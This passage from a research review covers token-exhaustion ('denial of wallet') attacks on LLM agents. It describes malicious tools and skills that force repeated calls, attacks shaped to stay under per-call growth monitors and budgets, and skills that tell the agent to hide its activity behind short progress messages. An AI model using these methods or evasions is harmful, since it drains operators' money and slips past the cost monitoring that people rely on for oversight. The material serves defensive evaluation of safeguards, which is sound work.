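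Under the attack that induced errors, budgets had the opposite effect on Qwen. The agent with budgets completed 48% of the tasks, compared with 43% for the agent without them, and used about 432,000 tokens per completed task instead of 508,000. But a five-point difference on 127 tasks could easily be due to chance, and DeepSeek's success rate fell with budgets under the same attack.

Most of the completed tasks depended on the recovery pool. Chen and colleagues also ran the Qwen agent with budgets but without recovery and averaged the results over all four levels of each attack.

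| Attack | Success with recovery | Success without recovery | Share of the recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent context | 58% | 21% | 39% |
| Oversized output | 64% | 23% | 19% |
| Induced errors | 55% | 31% | 32% |

Without recovery, the budgets stopped the waste but usually stopped the task as well. Adding recovery more than doubled the success rate under the first two attacks and used less than 40% of the tokens in the pool. Operators who impose tight budgets should therefore also decide what happens after a session reaches one. A clean restart from verified records seems well worth the tokens it uses.

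The experiment made recovery easier, though, because each attack could make only a limited number of insertions or errors per task, and the oversized-output attack could make only one. Once an attack reached its limit, the restarted agent had tools that behaved normally. A malicious server that behaved the same way on every call would attack the restarted agent too, and the pool would run out after at most three attempts.

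### Attacks and tasks outside the trials

None of these attacks closely resembles a gradual, task-correct one. An extra 512 KiB in one tool result is easy to see without a running total, and any host that counts failures can detect a series of timeout errors. The persistent-context attack comes closest, because text that stays in the conversation should add tokens to every later call, but its effect suggests that this rarely happened. At roughly four bytes per token, four insertions of 128 KiB contain about 131,000 tokens, yet the Qwen agent without budgets used only 95,000 more tokens than usual, which is fewer than it would need to read each insertion once. By the same estimate, the agent read the 512 KiB tool result between five and six times.

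If the system faced Zhou and colleagues' malicious server, the node's budget should limit the waste. But the session would probably end without an answer, because the agent needs the delayed result to complete the node and a restarted agent would face the same demands. The operator would lose less money and could trace the failed node to the tool responsible.

A server that returned the right result with a moderate amount of unnecessary text would be harder to stop. The agent would complete the node within its budget, the host would find the correct change in its records, and the certificate would unlock a new budget for the next node. The attacker could waste whatever part of each budget the node didn't need. Requiring verified progress limits how much a session can consume without achieving anything, but it doesn't show how much the completed work should have required.

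The method also needs tasks whose progress a host can check. Customer service suits it well, because a database shows whether a refund or booking exists. Someone still has to write the task graph and the completion rules for each kind of request. The records must also be trustworthy, and Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter them.

Many agent tasks have no such records. In a research task, the agent may read nineteen documents before it finds a useful one, and the host has no simple rule for deciding whether those nineteen were progress. Programming is an intermediate case because a host can run tests to verify a repair, but the agent may spend most of the session looking for the fault, while no test result changes. A progress-tied budget for such work needs a first allowance large enough to cover the search, and an attacker could use up all of it before the host expected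 any progress.

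## Replays of recorded sessions against growth monitors

A growth monitor can raise an alarm after one large addition to the model's input, long before the session reaches a limit on total spending. *Persistent Billable State* contains the main test of such a monitor. Zhang and colleagues recorded attacks on agents, then replayed the recordings to find where a growth rule and several fixed limits would have stopped each session.

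### The recordings

Zhang and colleagues built DoW-Bench ("denial of wallet"), a test program that gives an agent a malicious tool and records the tokens and tool calls of every turn. They recorded 243 sessions with six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Nemotron 120B and Qwen-3-235B. Thirty-five of these sessions contained no attack. Each session started with an empty history and a request of 2 to 10 tokens, and the average session lasted about six turns.

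They used six types of attack. In the simplest, the tool returns a similar amount of unnecessary text each time and suggests another call. The other five vary the form and length of the text, spread the calls over several tools, start small and grow later, lead the model to write long output, or adjust to the agent's behaviour.

The table shows total input divided by the input of the first call, for the four attack types that ran on every model family.

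| Model | Honest sessions, median | Honest sessions, highest | Attacked sessions, medians of the four types | Attacked sessions, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 209 | 440 to 5,778 | 11,116 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 38 | 107 to 331 | 402 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 133 | 1 to 119 | 2,437 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 26 | 269 to 5,561 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55 | 59 | 1,426 to 3,847 | 5,750 |
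| Qwen-3-235B | 1 | 1 | 485 to 1,011 | 1,460 |

The highest ratio, 14,293, comes from a single Mistral Large session and is a poor guide to the usual effect. With Llama, the attack that varied its text had a median ratio of 1, although one session reached 2,437. The median means that the attack failed in at least half of its 11 sessions, with the agent stopping after one call.

The 69 attacked sessions with a listed price cost $0.82 on average, and 51 of them passed the ten-cent limit described earlier. That average is high for a short request but not for an agent working on a large task. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used the programming agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. At list prices, the median session cost $0.61 and the average step cost $0.11.

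### Why the input ratio stands apart

The ratio of 14,293 is not comparable to Zhou and colleagues' highest figure, 658, which compares output with that from an honest server given the same request. Zhang and colleagues' input ratio rises above 1 as soon as the agent makes a second call, even in an honest session.

Their ratio also depends heavily on the length of the first input. With a first input of P tokens, N calls and tool results of T tokens each, it equals

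N + N(N − 1)/2 · T/P

The table applies this formula to 20 calls with results of 1,000 tokens each.

| First input | Total input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 192,000 tokens | 1,920 |
| 2,000 tokens | 230,000 tokens | 115 |
| 10,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens | 39 |

The tool adds the same text in all three sessions, and the session with the lowest ratio uses the most tokens. The requests in DoW-Bench were only a few words long, so the first inputs were probably short, which would raise all the ratios.

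Dividing each attacked median by the honest median for the same model gives a ratio more comparable to Zhou and colleagues' figure. The ratios range from 3 to 9 for GPT-4o-mini and from 11 to 235 for Mistral Large. They still measure input, and they are rough estimates because the attacked and honest sessions may have had first inputs of different lengths.

Much of the amplification comes from the number of calls. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran 40 sessions in which every agent made four tool calls in four turns. Sessions with three of the attack types cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as honest sessions. A monitor of total cost would have little to detect in sessions that short. Large costs build up later, as the agent keeps calling the tool and the host pays for the growing history.

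### Keeping, dropping or summarizing old results

A host can slow that growth by keeping less of the history. In the 12-task experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues kept, dropped or summarized old tool results. They ran each task from the start under each policy instead of editing a recording. The 144 sessions used models on two services, Mistral and Groq.

The table shows how much more it cost on average to keep everything, in the version of the tasks with added filler.

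| Service | Extra cost compared with dropping | 95% confidence interval | Extra cost compared with summaries | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 35.9% | 32.5% to 39.4% | 30.0% | 27.7% to 32.5% |
| Groq | 22.3% | 15.6% to 28.8% | 21.2% | 15.0% to 27.3% |

Keeping everything cost more in 47 of the 48 single-task comparisons, but the median difference was only about a hundredth of a cent per task. The sessions were short and had a modest amount of filler, so the percentages do not show how much an attack could add. In a longer session the host would pay for each old result more often, and the gap should widen.

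Dropping old results saved money but made the agent fail more often on tasks that needed a record from each step. It succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts, compared with at least 10 when the host kept everything. With Mistral, keeping everything cost 38.9% more per session. But dropping old results cost at least 3.6 times as much per successful task.

Those tasks were a worst case for deletion, because each record appeared once and the agent needed all of them. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder form on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The host kept the ten latest tool results and replaced older ones with a placeholder. In four of five model configurations, this cut the cost by 51% to 57%, and the share of solved problems changed by −4.0 to +2.8 percentage points. The loss may have been so small because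 a programming agent can usually reopen a file if it needs the text.

*Context Has a Price* (2026) points out that prompt caching can reduce these savings, because the host pays full price again for everything after a changed result. In *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), methods that used about 60% of the tokens on SWE-bench still cost 71% to 95% as much. Deleting text can also increase the cost if the agent then has to look for it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results increased the cost by 6.8%.

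In Zhang and colleagues' test, summaries avoided most of the failures that deletion caused, and they remove much of the filler an attacker might add. But the host needs rules that recognize the important facts in each tool's results, and even a short summary can lead the agent to make another call. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine summaries with limits on how far a session may continue.

### The growth rule

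It makes sense to monitor input, since it accounts for most of the cost of an agent's work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found this for programming agents, even with caching, and output made up only 11.2% of the cost in Zhu and colleagues' sessions.

Let p₁ be the number of tokens in the first input and pₜ the number in the input of call t. The growth at call t is

Δpₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

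At the moderate setting, the host raises an alarm if either of these conditions holds:

- Δpₜ is more than 10,000 tokens.
- Δpₜ is more than three times p₁ and also more than 2,000 tokens.

The first condition detects very large additions in any session. The second detects additions that are large compared with the start of the session, and its 2,000-token minimum prevents alarms about small results after a very short request. A strict setting uses 5,000 tokens and twice the first input, and a relaxed one uses 50,000 tokens and ten times the first input. Both keep the 2,000-token minimum.

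Suppose an agent's first input has 2,000 tokens, and a malicious tool returns enough text to raise the next input to 9,000. The input has grown by 7,000 tokens, which is less than 10,000 but more than three times the first input (6,000), so the host correctly raises an alarm. If the tool added 7,000 tokens at every step, 20 calls would use 1.37 million input tokens. A host that estimates the length of the next input before sending it can stop after the first call, having used only 2,000.

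Suppose a user asks a brief question, with a first input of only 300 tokens, and the agent opens a harmless document of 2,500 tokens, or about four pages. The growth exceeds both thresholds, 900 and 2,000 tokens, so the host raises an alarm again. This alarm is false because the agent did what the user asked.

The second condition matters only when the first input is shorter than about 3,333 tokens, because three times any longer input exceeds 10,000. Many agents start with long instructions and a long list of tools, so for them the rule amounts to a fixed limit of 10,000 tokens on the growth at each call.

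The rule does not add up small excesses as CUSUM does, so it misses slower attacks. Cumulative limits on tokens, calls or spending are needed to catch them.

### Replaying the attacks

In the replay, Zhang and colleagues applied the growth rule together with fixed limits on input tokens, tool calls and spending. A program read the recorded token counts in order and noted the first turn at which the rule or any limit would have stopped the session. It made no new model calls.

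Of the 80 recorded files, 28 contained only summaries and could not be replayed. The other 52 included 41 attacks that continued over several turns. The safeguards stopped all 41 at the strict, moderate and relaxed settings. In a replay with a revised limit on tool turns, the growth rule triggered first in 40 of the 41 attacks, and the token limit triggered first in the other.

Zhang and colleagues measured the growth rule's contribution by removing it and replaying one session of each attack type at the moderate setting. The table shows each session's cost up to and including the turn at which it was stopped.

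| Attack type | Cost with all safeguards | Cost without the growth rule |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text each time | $0.022 | $0.151 |
| Varying form and length | $0.024 | $0.100 |
| Several tools | $0.128 | $0.128 |
| Small at first, larger later | $0.020 | $0.128 |
| Long model output | $0.010 | $0.114 |
| Adjusts to the agent | $0.008 | $0.117 |

Without the growth rule, the fixed limits still stopped every session. For five of the six types, however, they did so at the fourth, fifth or sixth turn instead of the second or third, and the session cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much. The growth rule saved between 8 and 13 cents per attack, which is small for one session but could matter to an operator whose agents call the same malicious tool thousands of times.

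A simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens, also stopped all six attack types, but at turn 4.67 on average, after 26.1% of the recorded attack had gone through. A slightly modified growth rule stopped them at turn 2.33 on average, after 5.1%. Since both rules detected every attack, the case for a growth monitor here is that it stops attacks sooner.

Even if the 41 attacks had been independent, the perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. The attacks came from the same six designs, so the score is weaker evidence about other attacks than 41 independent attacks would provide.

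### False alarms on honest sessions

Zhang and colleagues ran 210 honest scenarios with each of five models, for a total of 1,050 sessions. At the moderate setting, the growth rule raised false alarms in two sessions (a false-positive rate of 0.19%), one with GPT-4o-mini and one with Mistral Small. If the sessions were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.7%, but the uncertainty is larger because all five models ran the same 210 scenarios.

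Both false alarms followed a very short first input, as in the example of the four-page document. Zhang and colleagues tried treating every first input shorter than 768 tokens as if it had 768. This removed both alarms but let slightly more of each attack through, 5.05% on average instead of 4.13%. They chose this correction after seeing the errors, and kept the original rule for their main results. The correction raises the threshold for the shortest sessions only from 2,000 tokens to 2,304, so the legitimate 2,500-token document would still set off an alarm.

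The more serious problem is that the honest sessions were short. They averaged 3.2 turns, and 66 of them had only one, which leaves no growth to measure. The rule raised three false alarms in 2,292 chances, or 0.13% per turn, and two of the three were in the same session. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median programming session has about 16 steps and the mean is more than 80. At 0.13% per step, the rule would interrupt about 2% of 16-step sessions and 10% of 80-step sessions, if the steps were independent.

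Programming agents may also read longer texts than the agents in the test. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, the input grew by an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per step, well below the threshold, but some steps added far more. Among steps where the provider read 128,000 to 256,000 tokens from its cache, 1% of those in Claude Code added more than 10,100 uncached tokens, and 1% of those in Codex added more than 21,000. Some of this was old text that had dropped out of the cache, so the figures overstate growth. If the input grew by more than 10,000 tokens at 1% of steps, the rule would interrupt about 14% of 16-step sessions and more than half of 80-step sessions. An operator of programming agents would probably need a higher threshold.

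The 0.19% rate also covers only the growth rule. An operator who adopted all the safeguards would get false alarms from the fixed limits as well. The moderate setting allows 50,000 input tokens per session, while the honest customer-service tasks in *Bounded Autonomy* averaged about 139,000 to 179,000 input and output tokens combined. The moderate limit on tool turns stopped all 60 of the long workflows described in the previous section.

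### Live sessions

Replaying a recorded session shows where a safeguard would have stopped it, but not whether a working host can apply the safeguard in time. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their monitor in live agents, after each tool result arrived and before the next model call. They tested 25 attacked sessions, covering five attack types and five combinations of provider and model. The monitor intercepted 23 before the host sent the next call, and either the growth rule or the limit on tool calls responded first in each. The other two, both on Groq, ended when the service rejected the input as too large.

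A second trial used Mistral Small with real MCP connections. The monitor stopped all 10 attacked sessions and let all 20 benign four-step sessions finish. The growth rule triggered first in four of the attacked sessions, a smaller share than in the replay, and the token limit triggered first in the other six. The checks took a median of 0.03 milliseconds per session, which is negligible in sessions that lasted about four seconds.

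These trials are good evidence that a host can make the decision before it processes the next input. They provide little evidence about the false alarm rate, because a monitor with a true rate of 3% would still have a better than even chance of raising no false alarms in 20 sessions.

### How many alarms would be real

Whether an operator can act on an alarm depends on how common attacks are. If q is the share of sessions under attack, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

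d·q / (d·q + f·(1 − q))

Suppose one session in 10,000 is under attack, the monitor detects every attack, and its false-positive rate is 0.19%. In 10,000 sessions it raises one true alarm and about 19 false ones, so only 5% of its alarms are real.

The table repeats the calculation for other attack frequencies and for the false-positive rates estimated above for sessions of 16 and 80 steps. It assumes perfect detection throughout.

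| False-positive rate | 1 attack in 100 sessions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% (as measured) | 84% | 35% | 5% |
| 2% (16 steps) | 34% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% (80 steps) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

Nobody has measured how often these attacks happen in ordinary use, so an operator cannot tell which column applies. A tool already under suspicion might belong in the first column, and most others probably belong in the last.

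If one session in 10,000 is an attack, ending the session at every alarm isn't worthwhile. In the replay, the growth rule saved at most 13 cents per attack compared with the fixed limits alone, and the operator would interrupt 19 honest users to save that amount. It makes more sense for the host to summarize the new tool result and continue, or to ask the user to confirm. The host could also count alarms by tool, as in the LeechHijack example.

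### What the recordings cannot settle

Zhang and colleagues designed both the attacks and the rule that detects them, and their results show that the rule works on additions of the size they chose. Attacks by other researchers would be a fairer test, though the rule may detect some of them better than others. In Zhou and colleagues' main attack, the model writes about 9,500 to 15,000 tokens per call. If the host keeps that text in the history, the input grows by about that much per call, and the growth rule should usually detect it. No one appears to have tested this. *Bounded Autonomy*, which cites Zhang and colleagues' work, compares its own system only with an unprotected agent.

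A replay also cannot show how the user, the agent or the server would react to the host's intervention. It ends at the first alarm, so it measures the cost fairly up to that point. In real use, the user may restart the task after the host stops it, and the same tool may attack the new session. Four attempts that each stop at 2 cents cost 8 cents and still produce no answer. If the host shortens a result instead of stopping the session, the agent may call the tool again for the missing part, or a malicious server may change what it sends. The live sessions could in principle have shown such reactions, but the host ended them too early.

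Other researchers cannot check the replay because Zhang and colleagues released neither their code nor their recordings. They cite the risk of misuse, which is a reasonable concern for the attack material but a weaker one for the honest sessions. The records of the original runs also omit some settings, including the maximum number of turns, which affects how large an attack can become.

The growth rule is simple enough to program from its description. Zhu and colleagues have published the token counts for every step of their 4,265 sessions, with the text removed. Running the rule on these counts would require no attack material and would give a false-positive rate for real programming work.

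## Measurements in a working agent installation

Most of the experiments described so far ran in emulators or purpose-built test programs, where an agent has a few tools and a short starting prompt. An agent in everyday use sends much more text with every call and can often write and run its own programs. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack under these conditions. The agents wrote far less text than those in Zhou and colleagues' emulator, and most of the extra cost came from reprocessing text already in the conversation.

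The study first appeared in March 2026 as *Clawdrain: Exploiting Tool-Calling Chains for Stealthy Token Exhaustion in OpenClaw Agents*. The revised version drops "stealthy" from the title and argues that an attack is not stealthy just because the agent still gives the right answer.

### The installation and the skill

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people can run on their own computers and extend with skills from a public registry using a single command. Dong and colleagues installed a malicious skill with OpenClaw's standard installer and kept the honest skill that handled the same kind of query. The agent also had a shell (a program for running commands), Python, file access and web search. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and every session started with an empty history.

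The skill makes the agent complete several rounds of a supposed verification procedure. In each round, the agent must submit a long text to the skill's script, which requires another submission if the text contains a mistake. After the last round, the script returns the correct result. Dong and colleagues tested the attack at three strengths, which differ in text length and number of rounds.

The measurements come from one version of OpenClaw with its default settings. The figures could be quite different for a host that has a shorter starting prompt or gives its agent no shell.

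### Tokens and cost per request

The table shows the median for each condition. The amplification factor is the median input under attack divided by the median input of ordinary requests on the same model.

| Model | Attack | Input tokens | Amplification factor | Output tokens | Cost per request | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 13,337 | 1.00 | 267 | $0.019 | Yes |
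| | Weak | 57,363 | 4.30 | 908 | $0.081 | Yes |
| | Medium | 91,556 | 6.86 | 567 | $0.120 | Yes |
| | Strong | 218,697 | 16.40 | 1,273 | $0.286 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 54,011 | 1.00 | 719 | $0.008 | Yes |
| | Weak | 149,523 | 2.77 | 2,636 | $0.022 | Yes |
| | Medium | 147,991 | 2.74 | 2,139 | $0.021 | Yes |
| | Strong | 154,844 | 2.87 | 3,667 | $0.023 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 60,593 | 1.00 | 343 | $0.187 | Yes |
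| | Weak | 256,792 | 4.24 | 1,943 | $0.800 | Yes |
| | Medium | 229,354 | 3.79 | 3,634 | $0.743 | Yes |
| | Strong | 310,394 | 5.12 | 5,333 | $1.011 | No |

These factors are less precise than those from the emulator's matched sessions. Dong and colleagues' baseline is a comparable ordinary request, which need not follow the same steps as the attacked one, so some of the increase may come from the difference in the work. This difference could explain part of a threefold increase more easily than part of a sixteenfold one. Dong and colleagues also do not give the number of runs behind each median.

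Gemini has the highest factor partly because its ordinary requests used so few input tokens. The strong attack added about 250,000 input tokens on Claude, 205,000 on Gemini and 101,000 on DeepSeek.

Ordinary use of OpenClaw would exceed some of the fixed limits discussed earlier. The moderate setting in Zhang and colleagues' replay allowed 50,000 input tokens per session. The median ordinary request used more than that on both DeepSeek and Claude, so the limit would have interrupted at least half of those ordinary sessions.

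A single spending limit for all three models would not work either, because an attacked request on DeepSeek cost about 2 cents and an ordinary one on Claude cost about 19 cents. Any limit low enough to stop the attack on DeepSeek would also stop ordinary work on Claude.

### Scripts instead of long outputs

At the strong setting, an agent that wrote out all the required text would have produced at least 10,000 output tokens, but Gemini's median was 1,273. The text followed a simple pattern, so an agent with a shell could write a short program to generate it. Gemini wrote parts of the text itself before switching to a script. DeepSeek used a script from early on, which explains why its input hardly changed as the attack grew stronger.

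Attacked sessions in OpenClaw had median outputs of 567 to 5,333 tokens, compared with averages above 57,000 in Zhou and colleagues' emulator. The two studies used different models and different malicious text, so scripting may not explain the whole gap. Still, an emulator can overstate the output an attack causes if its agents can't take this shortcut.

Dong and colleagues also tried a variant in which part of the required text changed each round, so the agent could not resubmit an earlier answer. In the recorded runs, this used more input than the original attack. DeepSeek read the new value each time and updated its script. In one session, it made only two more calls to the skill's script than in the baseline session, although the skill demanded more rounds than that. It probably ran several rounds from a single command, which a host that counts the model's tool calls would record as one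 call.

Scripts save output tokens, but the agent still has to write, run and sometimes repair them. Each step can take another model call, and every call includes OpenClaw's long starting prompt. If the starting prompt has 15,000 tokens, six more calls add 90,000 input tokens even if the tools return almost nothing.

OpenClaw's starting prompt contains its standing instructions, tool descriptions and files from the user's workspace. Dong and colleagues write that it also includes the full instructions of every enabled skill. According to the *Token use and costs* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the prompt includes only short descriptions of the skills, and the agent loads the full instructions when it needs them. The documentation covers a later version than the one Dong and colleagues tested, which may explain the difference. If the documentation is right, a malicious skill adds few tokens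 until the agent uses it.

### The part played by cached input

The provider had already processed and cached most of the input. Dong and colleagues priced all input at the full list rate, so their cost figures are upper bounds. The last column below estimates the cost if cached text is priced at a tenth of the ordinary rate, as on most Claude models, and ignores any surcharge for caching it.

| Model | Attack | Uncached input | Cached input | Cost at full price | Estimated cost with cache discount |
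|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 1,251 | 12,086 | $0.019 | $0.006 |
| | Strong | 20,474 | 198,223 | $0.286 | $0.063 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 5,076 | 48,935 | $0.008 | $0.002 |
| | Strong | 7,719 | 147,125 | $0.023 | $0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 9,113 | 51,480 | $0.187 | $0.048 |
| | Strong | 14,995 | 295,399 | $1.011 | $0.214 |

Cached text accounts for 91% of the input that the strong attack added on Gemini, 97% on DeepSeek and 98% on Claude. At the assumed discount, caching would cut the cost of an attacked request by about four fifths. It would reduce the amplification much less, because ordinary requests get the discount too. On Gemini, the attacked request would cost 11 times as much as an ordinary one, down from 15 times at full price.

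The split between cached and uncached text may be partly estimated. The cached share is 90.6% in both Gemini rows and in DeepSeek's row without an attack, which would be a surprising coincidence if all three were measured. Dong and colleagues used the providers' own data only where it was available.

### What an alarm would need to measure

At full prices, output made up only 3% to 11% of the cost of the attacked requests, so an alarm on output tokens would monitor a small part of the bill. An alarm set just above 1,298 output tokens, the highest ordinary average in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, would have missed the Gemini medians at all three strengths.

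An alarm set separately for each model would do better, since output at least tripled in seven of the nine attacked conditions. But the ordinary answers were short, with medians of 267 to 719 tokens, so an honest user who asked for a two-page report could also easily triple the output.

Zhang and colleagues' growth monitor, at its moderate setting, would probably have missed the attack on DeepSeek. New text is uncached the first time the model reads it. In a strong attack with the median count, DeepSeek read only 7,719 uncached tokens in the whole session, so no single call could have added enough new text to pass the monitor's 10,000-token threshold. The threshold based on the first input would be higher still, because OpenClaw's starting prompt is long. The attack might have set off the monitor on Gemini or Claude, because their uncached totals were larger, but nobody has tested this.

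Capping the length of tool results would not help much here either. OpenClaw limits a single result to between 16,000 and 64,000 characters, depending on how much text the model can accept. The attack on DeepSeek still consumed many tokens with far less new text than the upper limit allows, because the model processed the old text again on the additional calls. A running total of all input, cached and uncached, would have shown the increase on all three models. A count of model calls would have shown it too, at least in the two sessions for which Dong and colleagues report one.

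### Right answers and unnoticed attacks

Zhou and colleagues treat an attack as stealthy if the agent still gives the right answer. Dong and colleagues object that the user may have watched the agent make a series of odd calls on the way. They compare three settings:

- A chat window can show the repeated tool calls and their arguments, and the user also notices the delay.
- A terminal can replace these details with short progress messages. The malicious skill tells the agent to write such messages.
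- A scheduled run may show nothing while it is under way, because no one is watching. The logs and usage records still contain the activity.

The user's settings also affect how much they see of the agent's tool calls. According to the copy of the terminal documentation hosted by openskynet, the terminal shows each tool call as a card with its arguments and results, which the user can expand or collapse. According to the copy hosted by OpenClawBot, the agent sends its tool calls to the chat as separate messages if the user turns on a "verbose" setting. A terminal user with expanded cards could therefore see more than a chat user without that setting.

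The token count that OpenClaw's control page shows while an agent works can mislead users because it leaves out input tokens. During the strong attack on Gemini, the final count would have been about 1,300 tokens, although the model had read about 219,000. For the complete figures, a user can add token and cost details to every reply or ask for a cost summary from the session logs. These records can have gaps, because OpenClaw cannot account for a response that breaks off before the provider sends its final usage report. In that case, it marks the summary as incomplete.

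Dong and colleagues did not test any detector or ask anyone to look for the attack while using the agent. They also switched off scheduled runs to avoid unexpected bills. Their comparison of the three settings is plausible, but it is based on what each interface displays, and nobody has measured what people notice.

### A score for visibility

Dong and colleagues propose a score for how well an attack stays hidden. It compares an attacked session with a baseline session on four counts: model calls, calls to the skill's script, retries and time in seconds. For each count k, let x be the value under attack and b the baseline value. The relative excess is

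Δₖ = max(0, x − b) / max(1, b)

The score is then

S = c / (1 + Σ wₖ·Δₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The weight wₖ, between 0 and 1, represents how clearly the interface shows that kind of activity. A score near 1 means a correct answer with little visible excess. The score excludes token use because Dong and colleagues treat it as a measure of the attack's strength.

In one session with Gemini under the strong attack, the agent made nine more model calls and six more script calls than in the baseline session. It made no retries and took 56 seconds longer. Dong and colleagues report a score of 0.081 with every weight set to 1. Since 1/0.081 is about 12.3, the four excesses must add up to about 11.3.

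An ordinary request presumably never calls the malicious script, so b is 0 for that count and the six calls contribute 6. The nine model calls and the delay must contribute the other 5.3. Dong and colleagues do not give the baseline values, but three model calls and about 24 seconds would fit, because 9/3 + 56/24 is about 5.3.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If every weight were 0.5, the same session would score about 0.15. If the interface showed nothing, every weight would be 0 and the score would be 1, however many calls the agent made. Dong and colleagues did not measure the weights, so an operator cannot use the score to estimate what share of users would miss an attack. Scoring this way also assumes that all excess activity is a warning sign, but a user who sees nine more calls might just think the agent is being thorough.

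A session with DeepSeek scored 0.181, with six more model calls, two more script calls and a delay of 24 seconds. This is weak evidence that attacks on DeepSeek are harder to notice, because each model has only one session, and the DeepSeek session used the variant with changing text while the Gemini session used the original attack. Single sessions can also be far from typical, as with the Gemini session, which used 8.89 times the tokens of its baseline, about half the median factor of 16.40.

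### A costly run that failed

Under the strong attack, Claude used 5.12 times the baseline input and 15.55 times the baseline output but did not return the expected result. At full prices the run cost $1.01, compared with $0.19 for an ordinary request. The conversation grew so long that the host compacted it, and a recovery warning appeared. Compaction may have removed details the agent needed to finish the procedure, but Dong and colleagues do not establish why the run failed.

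The input figure for this run is less reliable than the others. Dong and colleagues estimated it by adding the maximum size of the context window (the most text the model can accept at once) to the tokens used after compaction, with an adjustment for the baseline. This method counts each token in the full window once, but the provider charges for a token every time the model reads it, so the real total may have been higher than 310,394.

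Studies that count only attacks with correct answers as successful would record this run as a failed attack, even though the operator paid about five times the usual price for a wrong answer. The wrong answer also makes the visibility score zero, yet a user could easily mistake the warning for an ordinary software fault and try again. A second attempt with the same result would bring the cost to about $2 at full prices. An operator who averages the cost of completed tasks would miss both attempts, so a host needs to include failed and interrupted sessions in the running total for each skill.

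## Incident records, vulnerability searches and code surveys

Dong and colleagues attacked their own installation, so their figures show what an attack can cost but not whether anyone has carried one out maliciously. Evidence from outside such experiments comes from public reports of agents that overspent, searches for flaws in agents' code, and a survey of the safeguards in published MCP software. The overspending reports mostly describe software faults, but they still matter for detection because a runaway agent can leave the same usage record whether a bug or an attacker caused the problem.

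### A catalogue of overruns

For *Token Budgets*, Khan collected 110 public reports about agent spending from 21 software projects, dated from 2023 to April 2026. Khan counts 63 as confirmed overruns. In another 28, maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for such a control and five borderline cases.

All the reports come from GitHub. Khan chose projects with at least 1,000 stars that either offered a budget setting or had a report about overspending. He then searched their reports for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". This method finds overruns efficiently, but it can't show how common they are, and Khan doesn't claim that it does.

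As a check, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without regard to cost keywords. Khan read 186 of their 3,461 reports and found 63 that might qualify (the match with the other 63 is a coincidence), spread over 12 of the projects. Overruns therefore also occur in projects that weren't selected for them. The check is rougher than the main catalogue because only one person classified the reports and had the full discussion for only about 25 of the 63.

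Khan's count of 63 confirmed overruns is less certain than it looks. Two people independently labelled each of the 110 reports as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a maintainer's statement, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement). Those labels mark 82 reports as bugs but do not identify confirmed overruns, which Khan counted through a separate grouping that the second person did not score. Some of the dates also conflict. Khan places the two search rounds that supplied nearly all the reports in summer and autumn 2025, yet 15 reports are from 2026.

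### Causes and costs

Khan sorted all 110 reports, including the feature requests, by cause.

| Cause | Reports | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 | 12 |
| Missing or wrong cost information | 22 | 9 |
| Growing model input | 13 | 7 |
| Growing stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control | 12 | 6 |
| Work handed to several agents at once | 11 | 6 |
| Settings lost on the way to the provider | 6 | 3 |
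| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

The counts are approximate, because a second person who sorted the reports agreed with Khan only moderately (a kappa of 0.44). Agreement was highest for the cost-information category (0.78), which is also the most problematic for a monitor. Every safeguard that adds up a session's tokens or dollars depends on accurate usage data, and in some of the cases Khan cites, the provider's response left out some of that data.

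The cases with several agents show how a budget can fail even when the data are right. Suppose three agents share a budget of 60 units and each is about to make a call that costs 23. If all three check the budget before any has recorded its spending, each sees enough money, and together they spend 69. When Khan reproduced this fault, the agents overspent in all 30 trials. When each agent had to reserve its money before the next could check, they stayed within the budget in all 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it occurs. A gradual attack that led an agent to split its work among helpers could get past a carelessly written limit in the same way.

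Khan also rebuilt a retry loop from the catalogue and ran it with a two-cent limit under five existing controls. Three counted steps or turns, and two checked the cost after each call. All five let the agent exceed the limit in all 30 runs. Checking the cost after each call restricts the overshoot to one call at most, but a step limit has no fixed relation to cost. In a test with a smaller limit, the step and turn limits let spending reach up to about 14 times that limit.

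Most of the reported losses are small. The largest, about $2,150 from a single user, dominates the catalogue's total. A fault that made the programming agent Claude Code repeatedly compact its conversation cost one user $235 in four days. The largest single call in the catalogue used up to two million tokens and came from a component that observed the agent. A call of that size is easy to detect, but the example suggests that a second model used to monitor an agent could itself consume many tokens.

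### How quickly people noticed

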